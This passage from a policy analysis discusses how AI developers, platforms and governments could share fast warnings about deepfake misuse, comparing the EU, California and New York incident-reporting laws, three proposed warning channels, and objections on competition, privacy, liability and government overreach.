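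Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are also planning a body without government oversight, the Standards Authority for Frontier AI. They hoped to launch it by early 2027, according to The Information's *Google, OpenAI and Anthropic AI Safety Group Takes Shape*. Stan (2026) reports in *Google, OpenAI, Anthropic plan a Standards Authority for Frontier AI* that it is modeled on FINRA, the private body that regulates American stockbrokers. The Authority could set a common format for warnings, but this is speculation, and its three founders already belong to the Forum.

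Companies outside these groups also tend to be less open. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (July 2026) graded developers on information sharing, giving Anthropic a B+, OpenAI and Google DeepMind a B-, Meta a D+ and xAI a D. The grades combine ten indicators, so they are only a rough guide to whether a company would answer an urgent message from a rival.

### Reports to governments

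Incident-reporting laws require developers to tell an authority what went wrong. Their definitions and deadlines make them a poor fit for viral content.

| Law | What a developer must report | Deadline | Who receives the report |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act, for the most capable general-purpose models | Serious incidents, including deaths, serious harm to health, disruption of critical infrastructure and breaches of laws protecting fundamental rights | "Without undue delay"; a voluntary code allows 2 to 15 days, depending on the harm | The EU's AI Office and, where appropriate, national authorities |
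| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | Critical safety incidents, such as catastrophic harm or an injury caused by losing control of a model | 15 days, or 24 hours if there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | The state's Office of Emergency Services, or another suitable authority in the 24-hour cases |
| New York's RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Safety incidents of a similar kind | 72 hours after the developer determines that one has occurred | A new office in the Department of Financial Services |

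The American laws cover catastrophes, so a fake nude or a false election video would almost never qualify. The EU definition is broader. Grok's images of digitally undressed people might have counted as serious harm to mental health or a breach of fundamental rights, and xAI had signed the safety chapter of the voluntary code. But xAI could have argued that the duty didn't cover its image generator. Even if it did, a 15-day limit counted from the surge on 31 December would have expired on 15 January, a day after X announced its wider restrictions.

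Even New York's 72-hour limit is a day longer than the 48 hours the TAKE IT DOWN Act gives platforms, and 48 hours is already too late for most viral posts.

None of these laws requires the authority to pass warnings to other developers. California's emergency office is to publish anonymised summaries once a year from 2027, which might reveal a recurring weakness but can't help during an incident. At the federal level, the White House's AI task force gave Emil Michael, one of its vice chairs, the job of establishing incident-reporting mechanisms in October, according to *Leading the Future stumbles as pro-safety PACs gain ground* (Hashim and Irwin, 2026). Those mechanisms could include a way to pass warnings back to industry.

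The Forum's brief warns against requiring reports before a company has analysed the incident, because early reports may be unreliable. That is true of reports about causes, which can take weeks to establish, but a warning to other companies doesn't need to explain the cause. A warning such as "This wording produces sexual pictures of real people" is useful within an hour, even if the sender later discovers that only some versions of its model were affected.

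### Three ways to build a faster channel

The Turing Institute researchers who found that AI played a role in at least 15 crises want the Forum to create new warning channels. Others take cybersecurity as a model. Companies in banking, energy and other industries have run information sharing and analysis centres for cybersecurity since the late 1990s. The American government's AI Action Plan of July 2025 proposed such a centre for AI security threats, and *Forging Global Cooperation on AI Risks* (Rice and Lindsey Curtet, 2025) presents cyber policy as a blueprint for cooperation on AI more generally. Governments could also take emergency powers to restrict an AI system directly.

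These proposals weren't designed specifically for deepfakes. The table gives a plausible version of how each would work in a deepfake incident.

| Proposal | Who would trigger it | What would be shared | How fast it could be |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| New Forum channels | The developer that notices the misuse | Prompts, ways past filters and warning signs | Hours, if each member has someone on call |
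| A sharing centre | Any member, including platforms | Hashes, prompts and web addresses, with limits on passing them on | Minutes for automated matching; hours if analysts check first |
| Emergency powers | A regulator or minister | An order to suspend a feature, with the evidence for it | Probably days, or less with strong evidence prepared |

New Forum channels would be the easiest to start because the members already have legal arrangements and secure ways to exchange information. However, these channels would do the least about copies already in circulation, unless the Forum admitted more platforms.

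A sharing centre could include model providers, platforms and search engines from the start. Cybersecurity centres commonly colour-code each message to show how widely recipients may share it. A deepfake centre could use the same method, letting platforms see a hash while only a few trained reviewers see the victim's name. The hard part would be getting small companies to staff it. The centre could also share only the warnings that someone had noticed, and a warning can sit unread in a queue for months, as happened with the Haifa video.

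Of the three, only an emergency power like the one Ofcom has suggested could have forced X to turn off image editing. *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) describes California's proposals as including emergency shutdowns, but those proposals respond to fears of much larger AI disasters. Shutting down a whole model because some users make fake nudes would be excessive when the developer could disable one feature.

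A sharing centre seems the best way to handle most deepfakes, and emergency powers seem a useful backup when the company responsible refuses to act. The centre should probably start with intimate images, because companies can usually judge them without deciding what is true about a war or an election.

### Objections

Competition law is a reasonable concern whenever rivals exchange information in private, but it should be manageable here. A hash or a prompt reveals little about prices or product plans, and the Forum has already designed its agreement to comply with antitrust law. The risk is greater if companies agree in advance to ban the same people or withdraw the same feature, because that begins to look like a joint decision about whom to serve. Letting each recipient decide for itself, as GIFCT and Lantern do, avoids most of the problem but makes enforcement uneven.

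Privacy is harder to protect. Other developers need the councillor's name to refuse requests for fake nudes of her, so staff at companies she has never dealt with would see it. Alerts about the people making the pictures carry the same risk of wrongful bans as Lantern's account signals. Companies could begin by sharing only hashes of confirmed abusive images, along with prompts that have had names removed, and share account details only in serious or repeated cases. They should also delete alerts after a fixed period.

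Liability gives companies a reason to stay quiet. A developer that warns others is admitting that its model made something harmful, and a victim's lawyer might use the message in court. Companies will also share less if sharing a problem triggers a duty to report it to regulators, according to the Forum's brief. Recipients take on a risk too. Under the EU's Digital Services Act, a hosting service can lose its legal protection if it knows about illegal content and doesn't act quickly, and a specific warning could establish that knowledge.

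A law could prevent courts from using a company's warning to other developers as evidence of fault, while leaving the company liable for the harm its product caused. In 2015, the US Congress gave similar protection to companies that share information about cyber threats. Excusing the underlying failure as well would be a mistake, because a company could then release a product carelessly and avoid liability by sending a warning.

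Government involvement may be the most serious objection. Anthropic and OpenAI sensibly consulted officials about when to reveal weaknesses in encryption, but the same arrangement would be dangerous for a video that embarrassed the government, because officials could label genuine footage as a deepfake and ask every platform to remove it at once. Critics of Ireland's election reporting system made a milder version of this complaint. Lantern's rule against accepting contributions directly from governments is a good model for the sharing centre. If officials send requests anyway, the centre should publish them once the incident is over, with victims' details removed. Emergency orders can't exclude the government, so the law would have to define narrowly when officials may use them.

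Open-weight models limit all of these proposals, because neither a warning nor an emergency order can withdraw a model that people have already downloaded. The Paris Call acknowledges the danger of people removing safeguards from such models, but also seeks to preserve the benefits of releasing them. Developers can still warn hosting sites about the specialised files people are using to make the fakes. Hugging Face could remove those files and check for new uploads, which would inconvenience newcomers but not people who already have copies. Warnings about pictures those people make have to go to the platforms instead.
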